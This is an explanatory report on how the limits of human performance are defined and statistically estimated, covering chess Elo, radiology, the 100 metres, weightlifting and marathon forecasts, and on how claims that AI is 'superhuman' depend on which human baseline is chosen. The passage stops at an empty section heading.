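# How the limits of human performance are estimated and compared with AI

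## What is meant by the limit of human performance

The limit of human performance in a field is the highest level people can reach, such as the strongest chess a person can play or the fewest errors a doctor can make in reading X-rays. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) compare AI systems with these limits. Developers and commentators call a system "superhuman" at a task when it outperforms humans, but whether they are right depends on which humans they mean.

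ARC-AGI is a series of visual logic puzzles that are easier for most people than for machines. An online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, announced that AI had passed the human baseline on the second version of the puzzles. A human baseline is a score obtained by having people do the same tasks as an AI system. The post used a baseline of about 53%, which its author drew from the technical paper on the puzzles. The official leaderboard put humans at 100%, which no system can surpass, so the announcement was true only against the 53% baseline.

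In a claim about human performance, the word "human" can refer to at least five levels. One is the typical practitioner, a person of ordinary skill among those who regularly do the task, such as an average club player in chess. Another is the demonstrated best, the highest performance an individual has been observed to reach under stated conditions, such as that of the strongest grandmaster on record in slow tournament games. A third is the attainable limit, the highest performance a human could reach under present conditions, whether or not anyone has reached it. Many people with a talent for chess never take it up, so the person who could have become the strongest player may never have played.

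Collective capacity is what a group, an institution or a whole field can achieve by pooling people, time and knowledge. An example would be a team of grandmasters with a week to agree on each move. The last limit is the optimum, the best result the task allows for any human or machine. In chess the optimum is perfect play, and nobody knows what that is from the starting position. It is known exactly for positions with seven or fewer pieces, because databases called endgame tablebases list each one as a win, a loss or a draw.

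By definition, the demonstrated best cannot exceed the attainable limit, and nothing exceeds the optimum. Collective capacity usually exceeds the best individual's performance, though a team of sprinters covers 100 metres no faster than its fastest member. The attainable limit is the hardest of the five to determine, because no one can observe it directly and statisticians have to infer it from past results.

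### Chess and the Elo scale

Chess has an unusually well-developed measure of skill, the Elo rating, named after the Hungarian-American physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number computed from game results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

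1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A rating advantage of 100 points raises the expected score to 0.64, 200 points to 0.76, and 400 points to 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After each game or event, the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. K is 10 for top players. If a weaker player with a rating of 1613 and a K of 32 has an expected score of 2.88 from five games but scores 2.5, the rating drops to 1601. A rating is therefore a kind of running average that settles where the player's actual scores match the expected scores.

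The table shows where several players fall on this scale. The last column gives the formula's result for a match against Magnus Carlsen of Norway, who leads the December 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE.

| Player | Rating | Expected points from 100 games against Carlsen at 2804 |
|---|---|---|
| Average club player | about 1500 | 0.05 |
| Dommaraju Gukesh, world champion, November 2026 | 2710 | 37 |
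| Magnus Carlsen, December 2026 | 2804 | 50 |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, 1997 | about 2850 (estimate) | 57 |
| Magnus Carlsen at his peak, 2014 and 2019 | 2882 | 61 |
| Stockfish, a leading chess program, November 2026 | about 3650 (engine list) | 99 |

Even in chess, "the best human" is ambiguous. Carlsen is the only player rated above 2800 on the December list, and he leads the next two by just 12 points, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). But he is not the world champion. Business Standard's *Gukesh vs Sindarov World Chess Championship 2026* (2026) reports that Gukesh won the title in 2024 and began his defence of it ranked 26th, the lowest position for a reigning champion since Elo ratings began. A program with a true strength of 2850 would rank above every current player but below Carlsen at his 2014 peak of 2882.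 The comparison with his peak is loose, because Elo ratings measure players against their contemporaries, so 2882 in 2014 may not mean the same strength as 2882 today.

The figure for Stockfish needs more caution because chess programs, or engines, earn their ratings by playing one another, and nobody has tied the current engine lists to the human one. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives the same version of Stockfish a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. Engines also have to be measured against each other at this level because, as Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, a grandmaster who played against one could not necessarily tell slightly superhuman play from strongly superhuman play.

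The gap of some 850 points between Stockfish and Carlsen is not a measurement, but Stockfish is clearly the stronger player. In 2014 a much older version played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world. Nakamura had the help of another engine in the first two games and began the last two with an extra pawn, but Stockfish still won each pair by 1.5 points to 0.5, with one win and one draw. Today's engines are superhuman in the sense that they surpass the typical practitioner and the demonstrated best, and almost certainly the attainable limit. They may still fall short of the optimum, as Stockfish did in 2017. It lost games to DeepMind's AlphaZero as both White and Black from the ordinary starting position, and a perfect player could not have lost with both colours.

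### Radiology, where the word has no clear meaning

Few fields have anything like a world ranking. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) at Stanford University reported that their neural network of the same name detected pneumonia in chest X-rays at a level "exceeding practicing radiologists". They had four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, label 420 images, and computed an F1 score for each radiologist and for the model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images marked as pneumonia that really show it) and recall (the share of pneumonia images that the reader catches), so false alarms and misses both lower the score.

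CheXNet scored 0.435, and the four radiologists averaged 0.387. The difference was narrowly statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084. The radiologists' individual scores were 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442. The model scored higher than three of them and slightly lower than the fourth, whose confidence interval overlapped almost completely with the model's.

Whether this result is superhuman depends on which humans CheXNet is compared with. It certainly reads chest X-rays better than 99% of people, but so does nearly any radiologist. It did better than the average of the four radiologists in the test, but no better than the best of them. Four people from one university are a weak basis for judging radiologists in general (recruiting a suitable expert panel is a separate problem). Their results are also almost no guide to how well the best radiologist in the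 world would do, and no rating list exists to identify that person.

The optimum is equally unclear, because the study had no independent record of who had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet against the labels of the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the labels of the other three and CheXNet, taking each set of labels in turn as the truth. Since the radiologists often disagreed, even a perfect diagnostician could not have matched them all and would have scored below 1. The model and the radiologists also had less information than a clinic would provide. They did not see the patient's history or a side view of the chest, and up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view.

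A claim that an AI system is superhuman is incomplete unless it specifies the cost and the exact version of the task, as well as the people used for comparison. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, while paid online workers averaged about 64% on a comparable set. But o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, costing roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat a top professional team at the video game, but in matches limited to a small share of the game's characters. Some of the best Go programs reliably lose to odd tactics that would not fool a human player.

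### Typical and maximum performance

Industrial psychologists distinguish a person's maximum performance, what they can do, from their typical performance, what they will do in ordinary work. This differs from the distinction between average practitioners and champions, because people at every skill level have both a maximum and a typical performance. Klehe and Anderson tested the idea in *Working Hard and Working Smart* with 138 people doing an Internet-search task. Under conditions meant to bring out maximum performance, participants' motivation rose significantly, in what they directed their effort at, how hard they tried and how long they persisted.

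The people who perform best when trying their hardest are only partly the same as those who perform best day to day. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, reported a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance, which means that they share about 18% of their variation. Ability was more closely related to maximum performance. This suggests that a short, well-paid test better shows what humans are capable of, while workplace records better show what an employer or a patient actually gets. An AI system might beat radiologists at the end of a long shift but lose to the same radiologists in a contest.

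A similar choice arises between a single record and a sustained average. Javokhir Sindarov, Gukesh's challenger for the world title, had a rating of 2782 in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Focus returns to the board as Gukesh Dommaraju defends chess world title* (2026) reports that he averaged a performance rating of 2837 over his first four major events of the year. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's results in one event would have been exactly as expected. Any such peak is partly luck, because a player whose ability never changed would still have good and bad events, and the best of them would overstate that ability. When Elo rated past champions, he took a middle course and used each player's best five years.

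Whether the limit should be the best or the average performance depends on the task. One proof of a theorem is enough to show that a human can prove it. For reading X-rays, the average matters more, since every patient gets a separate reading.

### Why the choice of reference point matters

The date at which AI "passes humans" can differ by years depending on the reference point. If the standard is beating the world champion in a match, AI passed humans at chess in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But Manheim observes that chess programs did not become wildly better than the best grandmasters until about a decade later. A 1990 forecast that superhuman chess would arrive in 2007 would have been ten years too late by the first standard and about right by the second.

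Poker has a similar spread. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, counts 18 years between the first better-than-average program for limit Texas hold'em, in 1997, and a superhuman one in 2015. The 2015 program, Cepheus, solved the game, so the project in effect used optimal play as its threshold for "superhuman". An earlier program, Polaris, dates from 2007 and was the first to beat a group of professionals by a statistically significant margin. Using Polaris instead would shorten the gap to about ten years. For image classification, the same project counts only two years from average to superhuman, but it defined "superhuman" as half the human error rate, which does not correspond to any particular person's performance.

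How much the choice of human reference point shifts a forecast depends on the pace of progress. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that between 2023 and 2026 AI systems crossed documented expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering and structured diagnosis. Over the same period, the length of tasks that these systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach a reference point that requires tasks eight times as long after three doublings, or about 21 months. The same difference in human skill would have shifted a forecast far more during the decades when computer chess improved slowly.

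The choice of human baseline also affects whether AI appears to be ahead, and by how much. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that Epoch AI held on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Around forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on the benchmark, scored 22%. That was above the average team's score but below the teams' combined score, which counted a problem as solved if at least one team solved it.

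Low human baselines make AI look further ahead than it is. On ARC-AGI, o3 scores more than 20 points above the online workers' 64%, but about 10 points below one person who attempted all 100 of the benchmark's private puzzles and scored 98%. The puzzle sets differ somewhat, so neither gap is exact, but whether o3 leads or trails depends mostly on which humans it is compared with.

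## Estimating a limit from recorded results

Statisticians estimate the fastest attainable time for the 100 metres from official lists, which hold thousands of runs that came close to it. They measure how quickly results become rarer towards the top of the list and calculate the point beyond which there would be none. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. Insurers use the same theory to set premiums for burst dykes and air disasters, which are too rare to average over, as Tilburg University explained when two of its econometricians applied the theory to athletics. Another method uses only the succession of world records and extends its curve into the future.

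### From top results to an endpoint

Extreme value methods usually work on a scale where better results are larger numbers, so researchers convert running times into speeds. They then pick a threshold u, high enough that only very good results exceed it, and set aside everything below. By a central theorem of the field, the results above a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, almost regardless of how the rest are spread. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory*, derive this result and apply it to the fastest times in 34 swimming events. In this family, the share of above-threshold results that also exceed some higher value y is

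(1 + x(y − u)/s)^(−1/x).

The scale s, in the same units as the results, sets how far they spread above the threshold. The shape x governs how they run out. At x = 0 the formula turns into an exponential curve, on which the share falls by the same factor with every further step and never reaches zero. With a positive x it falls more slowly still. Neither case has a limit. If x is negative, the share reaches zero at a finite value, called the endpoint:

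endpoint = u + s/(−x).

Suppose that the threshold for male sprinters is 35.5 km/h, or 100 metres in 10.14 seconds, and that the scale is 0.44 km/h. (These numbers are invented but realistic.) A shape of −0.20 puts the endpoint at 35.5 + 0.44/0.20 = 37.7 km/h, or 9.55 seconds. A shape of −0.15 puts it at 38.4 km/h, or 9.37 seconds. The difference of 0.18 seconds is larger than the 0.11 seconds between Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 and the best time by any other man, 9.69.

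Yet the two curves are nearly the same where most of the data lie. With a shape of −0.20, 28% of the results above the threshold are faster than 10 seconds, and with −0.15 it is 29%. The curves separate only near the top, so a few exceptional runs strongly affect the estimated limit. Out of 1,000 results above the threshold, the first curve predicts about three at 37 km/h (9.73 seconds) or faster, and the second about eight. The standard error of the shape is about 0.08 with 100 results above the threshold. With 1,000 it is about 0.025, which is still half the difference between the two shapes. An error in the scale usually offsets part of an error in the shape, so the estimated limit is somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest.

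A high threshold leaves few results, so the estimate varies a lot from sample to sample, while a low one includes ordinary results that may not follow the curve and so bias the estimate. Spearing and colleagues compared a range of thresholds and chose the 200 fastest swims in each event.

Taking the best result so far as the limit can only underestimate what is possible. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, note that the best result does about as well as a standard endpoint estimate when the shape is below −0.5, because results then cluster near the limit. Shapes in sport are often closer to −0.2, where results become sparse well before the limit. The standard formula can also give an impossible answer. In the sprint example, a shape of −0.25 puts the limit at 9.66 seconds, slower than Bolt has already run. Fraga Alves and colleagues designed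 an estimator that always gives a limit beyond the best result in the sample. They also provide a test of whether the shape is zero or negative, which is worth running before quoting a limit because the curve has no endpoint when the shape is zero.

### The 100 metres

John Einmahl, a statistician at Tilburg University, has estimated the limit of the 100 metres three times with different colleagues. In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), Einmahl and Magnus defined the limit as what was possible given the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. In this report's terms, that is an attainable limit rather than a forecast. They used the personal bests of 970 men and 578 women to estimate limits of 9.29 seconds for men and 10.11 seconds for women.

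Einmahl and Smeets (2011), in *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory*, used personal bests up to June 2008 to estimate limits for the 100 meters of 9.51 seconds for men and 10.33 seconds for women. *How Fast Can A Human Run The 100 Meter Sprint?* (2009), an early announcement of that work, also gives more cautious 95% bounds of 9.21 and 9.88 seconds. The most recent estimate, by Einmahl and He (2025) in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, uses far more data, with 25,244 times by 5,618 men and 11,654 times by 2,528 women.

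| Estimate | Results used | Men's limit (95% bound), seconds | Women's limit (95% bound), seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2006 | One personal best per athlete | 9.29 | 10.11 |
| Einmahl and Smeets, 2011 | One personal best per athlete, 1991 to mid-2008 | 9.51 (9.21) | 10.33 (9.88) |
| Einmahl and He, 2025 | Up to five yearly bests per athlete, 1991 to 2023 | 9.56 (9.49) | 10.34 (10.20) |
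| World record, November 2026 | | 9.58 | 10.49 |

Einmahl and He assume that each athlete has a personal endpoint, and they define the ultimate record as the fastest of these. Officials round times to a hundredth of a second, which creates many ties, so they first spread tied times evenly over the hundredth they share. They then converted times to speeds and fitted the fastest 5% or so, about 1,260 runs for men. The estimated shape parameters were about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women, with endpoints of 37.72 and 35.00 km/h, or 9.54 and 10.29 seconds. To avoid depending on one threshold, they repeated the calculation for every cut-off between the top 3% and the top 7%. Their final estimates, the medians of these results, were 9.56 seconds for men and 10.34 for women.

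The procedure behind a 95% bound on a running time gives a value below the true limit in 95% of samples, provided the model is right. The University of Amsterdam's *the ultimate 100 meter records how fast can we run* (2025) concludes from the men's bound that a time under 9.49 seconds is highly unlikely "anytime soon". Einmahl and He describe the estimate itself, 9.56 seconds, as a 50% bound that a sprinter may well beat.

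Most of the rise in the estimated limit from 9.29 to 9.56 seconds came before the larger dataset. By 2009 the estimate was already 9.51, still with one time per athlete. Small changes in the data or the threshold can shift the estimate this much. In the sprint example, changing the shape parameter from −0.20 to −0.135 would lower the limit from 9.55 to 9.29. The larger dataset mainly improved the precision. For men, the 95% bound was 0.30 seconds below the estimate in the earlier work and is now 0.07 below it.

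Much of this gain comes from the size of the men's dataset, which is 26 times as large as in 2006. Repeated times from the same man also help, because they show how concentrated the top results are among a few people. If a man's time is among the 1,000 fastest, on average 63% of his other times are as well, compared with about 4% if all the men were equally fast. Accounting for these differences between the men reduces the variance of the estimate by about 35%, for much the same reason that a survey is more precise when it samples each region separately.

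Later races provide a partial check on these estimates. Bolt ran 9.69 in August 2008 and 9.58 a year later, after the data for the first two estimates ended, and neither time beat either estimated limit. According to Men's Fitness' *100m world record* (2026), nobody else had beaten 9.69 by November 2026, and the fastest time of 2026 was 9.79. But almost no plausible race would have beaten a limit of 9.29, so the fact that it still stands is only weak evidence for it. Marathon runners have since run much faster than the 2006 study's limit for their event.

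Florence Griffith Joyner set the women's record of 10.49 seconds in 1988, before the data of Einmahl and He begin. The fastest time in their sample is 10.54, so their estimate does not use her run, but it is still consistent with it. Starting in 1991 also avoids mixing results from before and after officials introduced out-of-competition drug testing in 1989. *Sex differences in elite track and field performances* examined six events and found that all the women's records dated from 1983 to 1988, before that testing began. The gap between the record and the 95% bound is 0.29 seconds for women and 0.09 for men. Einmahl and He attribute the wider gap for women partly to the smaller number of women in the data, so it does not show that women have more physical room to improve.

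### Weightlifting and what a record measures

A sprint time measures how fast someone ran that day, but an Olympic weightlifting result is only a lower bound on what the lifter could have lifted, because it depends on which weights the lifter chose to attempt. Competitors get three attempts at each of two lifts: the snatch, which takes the bar overhead in one movement, and the clean and jerk, which takes two. They declare the weight before each attempt and may never lower it, and the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) gives the example of a lifter who makes 180 kg and 185 kg and then misses 190 kg. The official result is 185 kg, but the lifter might have managed 188 kg.

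Leonelli analysed 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes in 141 international competitions between March 2017 and May 2026. The model gives each competitor a hidden "capability" for each lift on each day, defined as the weight that he or she would make half the time on a first attempt. If c is the capability and w the weight on the bar, the chance of success on a first attempt is

1 / (1 + (w/c)^(1/t)),

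where t sets how much luck enters into a lift. With t at 0.02, a lifter makes a weight 2% below capability about 73% of the time, and one 4% below about 88% of the time. Misses count as evidence too, though weak evidence, since a lift can fail through bad timing or nerves.

Declared weights are informative in themselves because lifters know their own strength. After a successful first attempt, the second succeeds about six times in ten whether the lifter adds 2 kg or 10 kg. If lifters chose at random, the larger jumps would fail far more often. This suggests that lifters add more when they have more strength in reserve, so Leonelli treats each declared weight as a rough measurement of capability. Above an estimated threshold, capability follows a generalized Pareto distribution, and the endpoint formula gives a ceiling for each bodyweight and year.

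The next table compares these ceilings with those obtained by fitting the same distribution only to each competitor's best lift of the day, as in a record book.

| Lift and bodyweight | Heaviest lift since 2019, kg | Ceiling from best lifts alone, kg | Ceiling from all attempts, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's snatch, 110 kg | 200 | 212 | 206 |
| Men's clean and jerk, 110 kg | 242 | 257 | 245 |
| Women's snatch, 86 kg | 127 | 150 | 143 |
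| Women's clean and jerk, 86 kg | 161 | 180 | 187 |

For men, using best lifts alone gives ceilings 6 kg and 12 kg higher than the full model does. A best lift isn't always a lower bound on capability, because capability here means what a lifter could do half the time, and a lifter can sometimes succeed at a heavier weight. Lifters typically make their last attempt at about the limit of their capability, where they succeed about half the time, and those who succeed rise to the top of the list. Among the top 1% of best lifts, between 76% and 84% came on days that ended with a successful attempt, compared with 39% to 49% of all days with a successful lift. Leonelli estimates that on days that ended with a successful attempt, capability was 0.6 to 2.0 kg below the best lift. This luck stretches out the top of the distribution, which brings the shape parameter closer to zero and raises the estimated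 endpoint.

The size of the correction is uncertain. Competitions simulated from the full model produce slightly lighter top lifts than real ones, so Leonelli regards the 6 kg and 12 kg corrections as, if anything, too large. The correction goes the other way in the women's clean and jerk, where best lifts alone give a ceiling 7 kg lower than the full model, though Leonelli describes that tail as the least well determined of the four.

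Repeated results by the same athlete also make a limit harder to estimate. According to *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026), a study of dominance in men's tennis, analysts of extremes in sport typically either treat such results as independent or keep only each athlete's best. When Leonelli treated best lifts as independent, the probability that the men's clean and jerk has a ceiling was close to 1. It fell to 0.79 when the model linked results from the same person, because thirty competitions by one champion no longer counted as thirty separate draws from the human population.

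This result differs from the one for the 100 metres, where repeated times made the estimate more precise, because the two analyses treat athletes differently. Einmahl and He take the athletes on their list as given and look for the fastest endpoint among them, whereas Leonelli treats champions as a small sample of the champions there could have been. Leonelli's approach is closer to the definition of the attainable limit, which includes performances that no one has yet reached. It also shows that a long list of results by a few people can make a limit look more certain than it is. In the full model, which also links each athlete's results, the probability of a ceiling for men rises above 0.999. This is possible only because the model uses information from attempts and declared weights.

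That near-certainty depends on an assumption about how far below their limit lifters declare, which competition results can hardly test. If all lifters held back more, and luck played a correspondingly larger part in each attempt, the results would look almost the same. Leonelli therefore fixes t at 0.02, using evidence from outside competition. When people with training experience repeat a test of the heaviest weight they can lift once, their results typically vary by about 3.3%. When Leonelli instead estimated t from the competition data, it rose to 0.144. In that version, lifters start 17% below what they could lift, and the men's snatch has no upper limit.

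The version with no ceiling fits the competition results much better. With t fixed at 0.02, the model predicts that second attempts in the men's snatch succeed 66% of the time after an increase of 2 kg but only 40% of the time after one of 8 to 10 kg, whereas the real rate stays between 60% and 69%. Leonelli accepts the worse fit because the better-fitting version contradicts measurements of how much maximal strength varies. Varying t from 0.01 to 0.03, the range those measurements make plausible, changes the ceilings by at most 5 kg. The men's estimates are fairly reliable if the laboratory evidence applies to elite lifters in competition, but the competition results alone could not have established them.

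Modelling individual athletes can also help when a score has several parts. Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance*, model how decathletes perform in each of the ten events, given their results in the earlier ones, and then simulate the highest total an athlete could reach. Adding up ten separate limits would probably give too high a total, because one body is unlikely to be ideal for both the shot put and the 1,500 metres. According to Leonelli, they find that a score above 9,200 points is possible but unlikely.

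### Extending the sequence of records

The other method requires only the dates and values of successive records. For *The Citius End*, Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008) collected 3,263 world records set since the first modern Olympic Games in 1896. They divided the records into periods and fitted each period with a curve that approaches a final value exponentially. They estimated that records were at 75% of their final values in 1896 and 99% by 2008. The curves fitted closely, with an average r² of 0.91 (a perfect fit would be 1).

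Curves of this type always level off, so a close fit does not show that the final values are real. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* describes an earlier study that instead fitted a straight line to 100-metre records. Extended far enough, the line gave a race time of zero, which implies infinite speed. Knowledge of the human body rules out that forecast, but the record sequence does not contain that knowledge. Einmahl and He add that the method relies on few data and concerns the distant future, while they want to know how fast someone could run tomorrow.

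Speedrunning, in which players try to finish a computer game as quickly as possible under agreed rules, provides longer record sequences than most sports. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records. They found that improvements shrink in a regular way. If t is now the number of the record in its sequence, the next relative improvement is roughly

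A × t^b,

where A is the typical size of the first improvement and b is a negative number that sets how fast later ones shrink.

The records have a floor only if b is below −1, because the improvements then have a finite sum. If b is exactly −1, the improvements shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up without limit, so the record would eventually approach zero. With A at its typical fitted value of about 0.083, an exponent of −1.2 implies a floor at 66% of the first record, and −1.1 implies one at 43%. Erdil and Sevilla estimated an average of −0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.01 to −0.86, so they could not tell whether a typical speedrun has a floor. Every game must have one, since nobody can finish it in zero seconds, but even 50 records in a row can be too few to detect it.

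The same pattern is useful for short-range forecasts. After fitting their model to the first ten records in each category, Erdil and Sevilla predicted the size of later improvements with an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no further improvement. The largest errors came from a few sudden jumps that none of the models they tried predicted. They also applied the method to AI benchmark results collected up to November 2021. The exponent there was about −0.5, and progress showed no sign of approaching a floor.

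Record sequences also depend on both how close people are to a limit and how hard they are trying, which makes the two difficult to separate. Suppose that players made attempts at a constant rate and their skill never changed. If 10% of attempts would beat the current record, beating it would take ten attempts on average. On average, only 5% of attempts would beat the new record, so the next one would take twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that in the long run the waiting time would grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record. The factor is more than two because some attempts beat the record by a wide margin. In the actual data, the time between records stays roughly constant or grows slowly, so players must be making more attempts, finding better techniques, or both. A plateau could equally mean that people are near a limit or that they have lost interest in the game.

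Extreme value methods have a similar problem when conditions change during the period the data cover. Spearing and colleagues found a jump in fast swims in 2008 and 2009, when the rules permitted full-body suits, and had to adjust for it. In *How Low Can The Women's Marathon Record Go?*, Mabe and Smith (2026) used the times of the ten fastest women at each Chicago Marathon from 1998 onwards to estimate the chance that the limit is below 2 hours 10 minutes. The chance was 3% if they assumed steady improvement, but 98% if they let the trend change in 2016, just before a new type of running shoe came out. A model with a change in trend fitted the data better, though not necessarily with the change in 2016. Einmahl and Magnus avoided modelling trends by estimating only what is possible now, but that works only if conditions stayed much the same throughout the period of the data.

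### Which other fields have suitable data

An extreme value estimate requires at least several hundred top results on a common numerical scale, from people trying their hardest under similar conditions. Analysts also need to know which results belong to the same person. If people choose the difficulty of their own task, as weightlifters do, the analysis has to include those choices. Extrapolating records takes much less data but requires stable rules, a long run of dated records and an assumption about the shape of the curve the records follow. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* notes that work on extremes in sport has dealt almost entirely with events measured directly on a continuous scale, such as time or distance. Few intellectual skills have such a scale.

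*Anyone for chess?* (2026) models FIDE chess ratings above a high threshold, such as 2100. Because each rating reflects many games, a single lucky result matters less than in weightlifting. But Elo ratings are relative, so an endpoint would show how far one person could pull ahead of today's players, not how close a human can come to perfect play. Speedrunning has a more absolute measure, the time taken, and its public leaderboards keep the full history of records. Fraga Alves and colleagues applied endpoint methods outside skilled performance, to the lifespans of women who lived past 110.

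Radiology, software engineering and most other professions have no comparable lists. The CheXNet study had scores for only four radiologists, too few to fit a tail. Even a large set of examination results may not help, because if marks are capped at 100%, the formula could return the limit of the test instead of the limit of the people taking it. Mathematics has an enormous public record, but mathematicians choose which problems to attempt and rarely publish their failures. A published proof shows that someone could solve the problem, but not how much harder a problem they could have solved.

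## Why estimated limits move

Men have run the marathon faster than an estimated limit. In 2006 Einmahl and Magnus applied their endpoint method to the personal bests of 1,546 male runners, and Tilburg University announced that men could improve the world record by no more than 49 seconds. Paul Tergat of Kenya then held the record at 2:04:55, so the estimated limit was about 2:04:06.

Einmahl and Magnus's estimated marathon limit of 2:04:06 lasted two years. RunBlogRun reported from Berlin on 28 September 2008 that Haile Gebrselassie of Ethiopia had run 2:03:59, seven seconds faster. On 26 April 2026, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first official marathon in under two hours. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirms the record and lists Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia second in 1:59:41. The record has improved by 5 minutes 25 seconds since Einmahl and Magnus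 made their estimate, more than six times the improvement they thought possible.

Their other estimates have had mixed success. They thought women could improve the marathon record by about nine minutes, to roughly 2:06, and no woman has yet run that fast. But Tilburg University described Osleidys Menéndez's javelin throw of 71.70 metres as apparently unbeatable on paper, and China's Yan Ziyi threw 71.74 metres in May 2026. Carveth (2026), in *It's Official*, ranks Yan's throw second on the all-time list, so two women have now beaten Menéndez's mark.

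### What a limit for 2006 can predict

Einmahl and Magnus's *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* tied its limit to the knowledge, equipment and rules of 2006, so a faster run in 2026 cannot refute the estimate. The paper stated this condition before anyone beat the limit.

The defence works less well for 2008, because little about marathon running had changed in two years. More likely, the estimate was slightly off. The 2008 record beat it by seven seconds, or 0.1% of the running time, whereas the 95% bound that Einmahl later gave for the men's 100 metres was about 3% faster than the estimate. A 3% margin would have put the marathon bound at about 2:00:20, and no official run beat that until London in 2026. The true margin may have been smaller, since the marathon sample was larger. But by 2014 Dennis Kimetto of Kenya had lowered the record to 2:02:57, 69 seconds faster than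 the estimated limit, well before Nike put its new racing shoes on sale in 2017.

A limit that depends on these conditions is also hard to disprove, because any faster run could be taken as a sign that the conditions had changed. The limit is useful for judging performances from its own time, such as whether a new record is exceptional. It works as a forecast only while the conditions stay the same, and the method doesn't show how long they will.

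### Forecasts of the two-hour marathon

Forecasting a record requires predicting how conditions will change, but forecasters usually just assume that past improvement will continue. A projection in the statistics magazine Significance (2014), published a month after Kimetto's marathon record, fitted a straight line to each year's best speed since 1988 and extended it. In *A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon* (2019), Simon Angus instead fitted the sequence of world records with a curve that levels off. In *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021), Arderiu and de Fondeville used extreme value theory but let the limit change from year to year.

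| Forecast | Data | Main assumption | First official time under two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance, 2014 | Best time of each year, 1988 to 2014 | Speed rises in a straight line and current conditions continue | 2030 to 2037, or a few years earlier for a record |
| Angus, 2019 | World records since 1950 | Improvements shrink towards a final value | One-in-ten chance in May 2032 |
| Arderiu and de Fondeville, 2021 | The 200 fastest times from yearly top-100 lists, 2001 to 2019 | Steady improvement plus one jump in 2018 from new shoes | 10% chance before 2025, 50% before 2028 |

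Arderiu and de Fondeville's expected date of 2027 was closer than Angus's 2032, but the two dates stand for different probabilities. In their reading, Angus's model gave a chance of about 3% in 2020, rising to 10% by 2032. If these are yearly chances that rise steadily, the combined chance by the end of 2026 is nearly 30%, compared with roughly a third from Arderiu and de Fondeville's figures. Sawe's run was therefore somewhat early by both models but not very surprising, and one race is not enough to tell which model is better.

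The marathon time under two hours in London surprised both Angus and Sawe. Angus had expected a world record, but not a time under two hours, according to an interview in San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lowering the marathon mark*.

Angus's dates also depended heavily on individual races. Marathon Handbook's *Can We Calculate The Limits Of Human Performance?* reports that his original model reached a one-in-four chance of a two-hour marathon in March 2054. Two new records followed, the second a 2:00:35 by Kelvin Kiptum of Kenya, and in October 2023 Angus brought the date for about the same odds forward 27 years, to March 2027.

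The curve's final value, the estimated limit, also moved. In Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, Angus gives it as 1:58:05 in 2019, 1:55:40 in 2023 and 1:54:00 after Sawe's run. Since 2019, the record has improved by 2 minutes 9 seconds, while the estimated limit has fallen by just over four minutes. The gap between them has grown from 3:34 to 5:30, so by this measure men are further from their limit than in 2019. The comparison is not exact, because the 2023 figure is for a runner of Kiptum's standard. Even so, an estimate that falls faster than the record is weak evidence of where the record will stop.

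Arderiu and de Fondeville estimated the limit much less accurately for women than for men. They expected the women's record of 2:14:04 to last about another 15 years, and put the limit for 2025 at 2:12:55, or 2:12:06 at the fast end of the 95% interval. Ruth Chepngetich of Kenya ran 2:09:56 in 2024. Officials later suspended her for doping, so many people distrust that time, although it remains the record. But The Standard's *'No limits': Marathon world record holder Sawe chasing history* (2026) reports that Tigst Assefa of Ethiopia also beat the estimated limit, running 2:11:04 in September 2026. The model used the same shape parameter for men and women at three distances, and it allowed for no improvement in shoes after 2018 beyond the general trend. Either choice could have made the women's limit too slow.

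### Equipment, training and new runners

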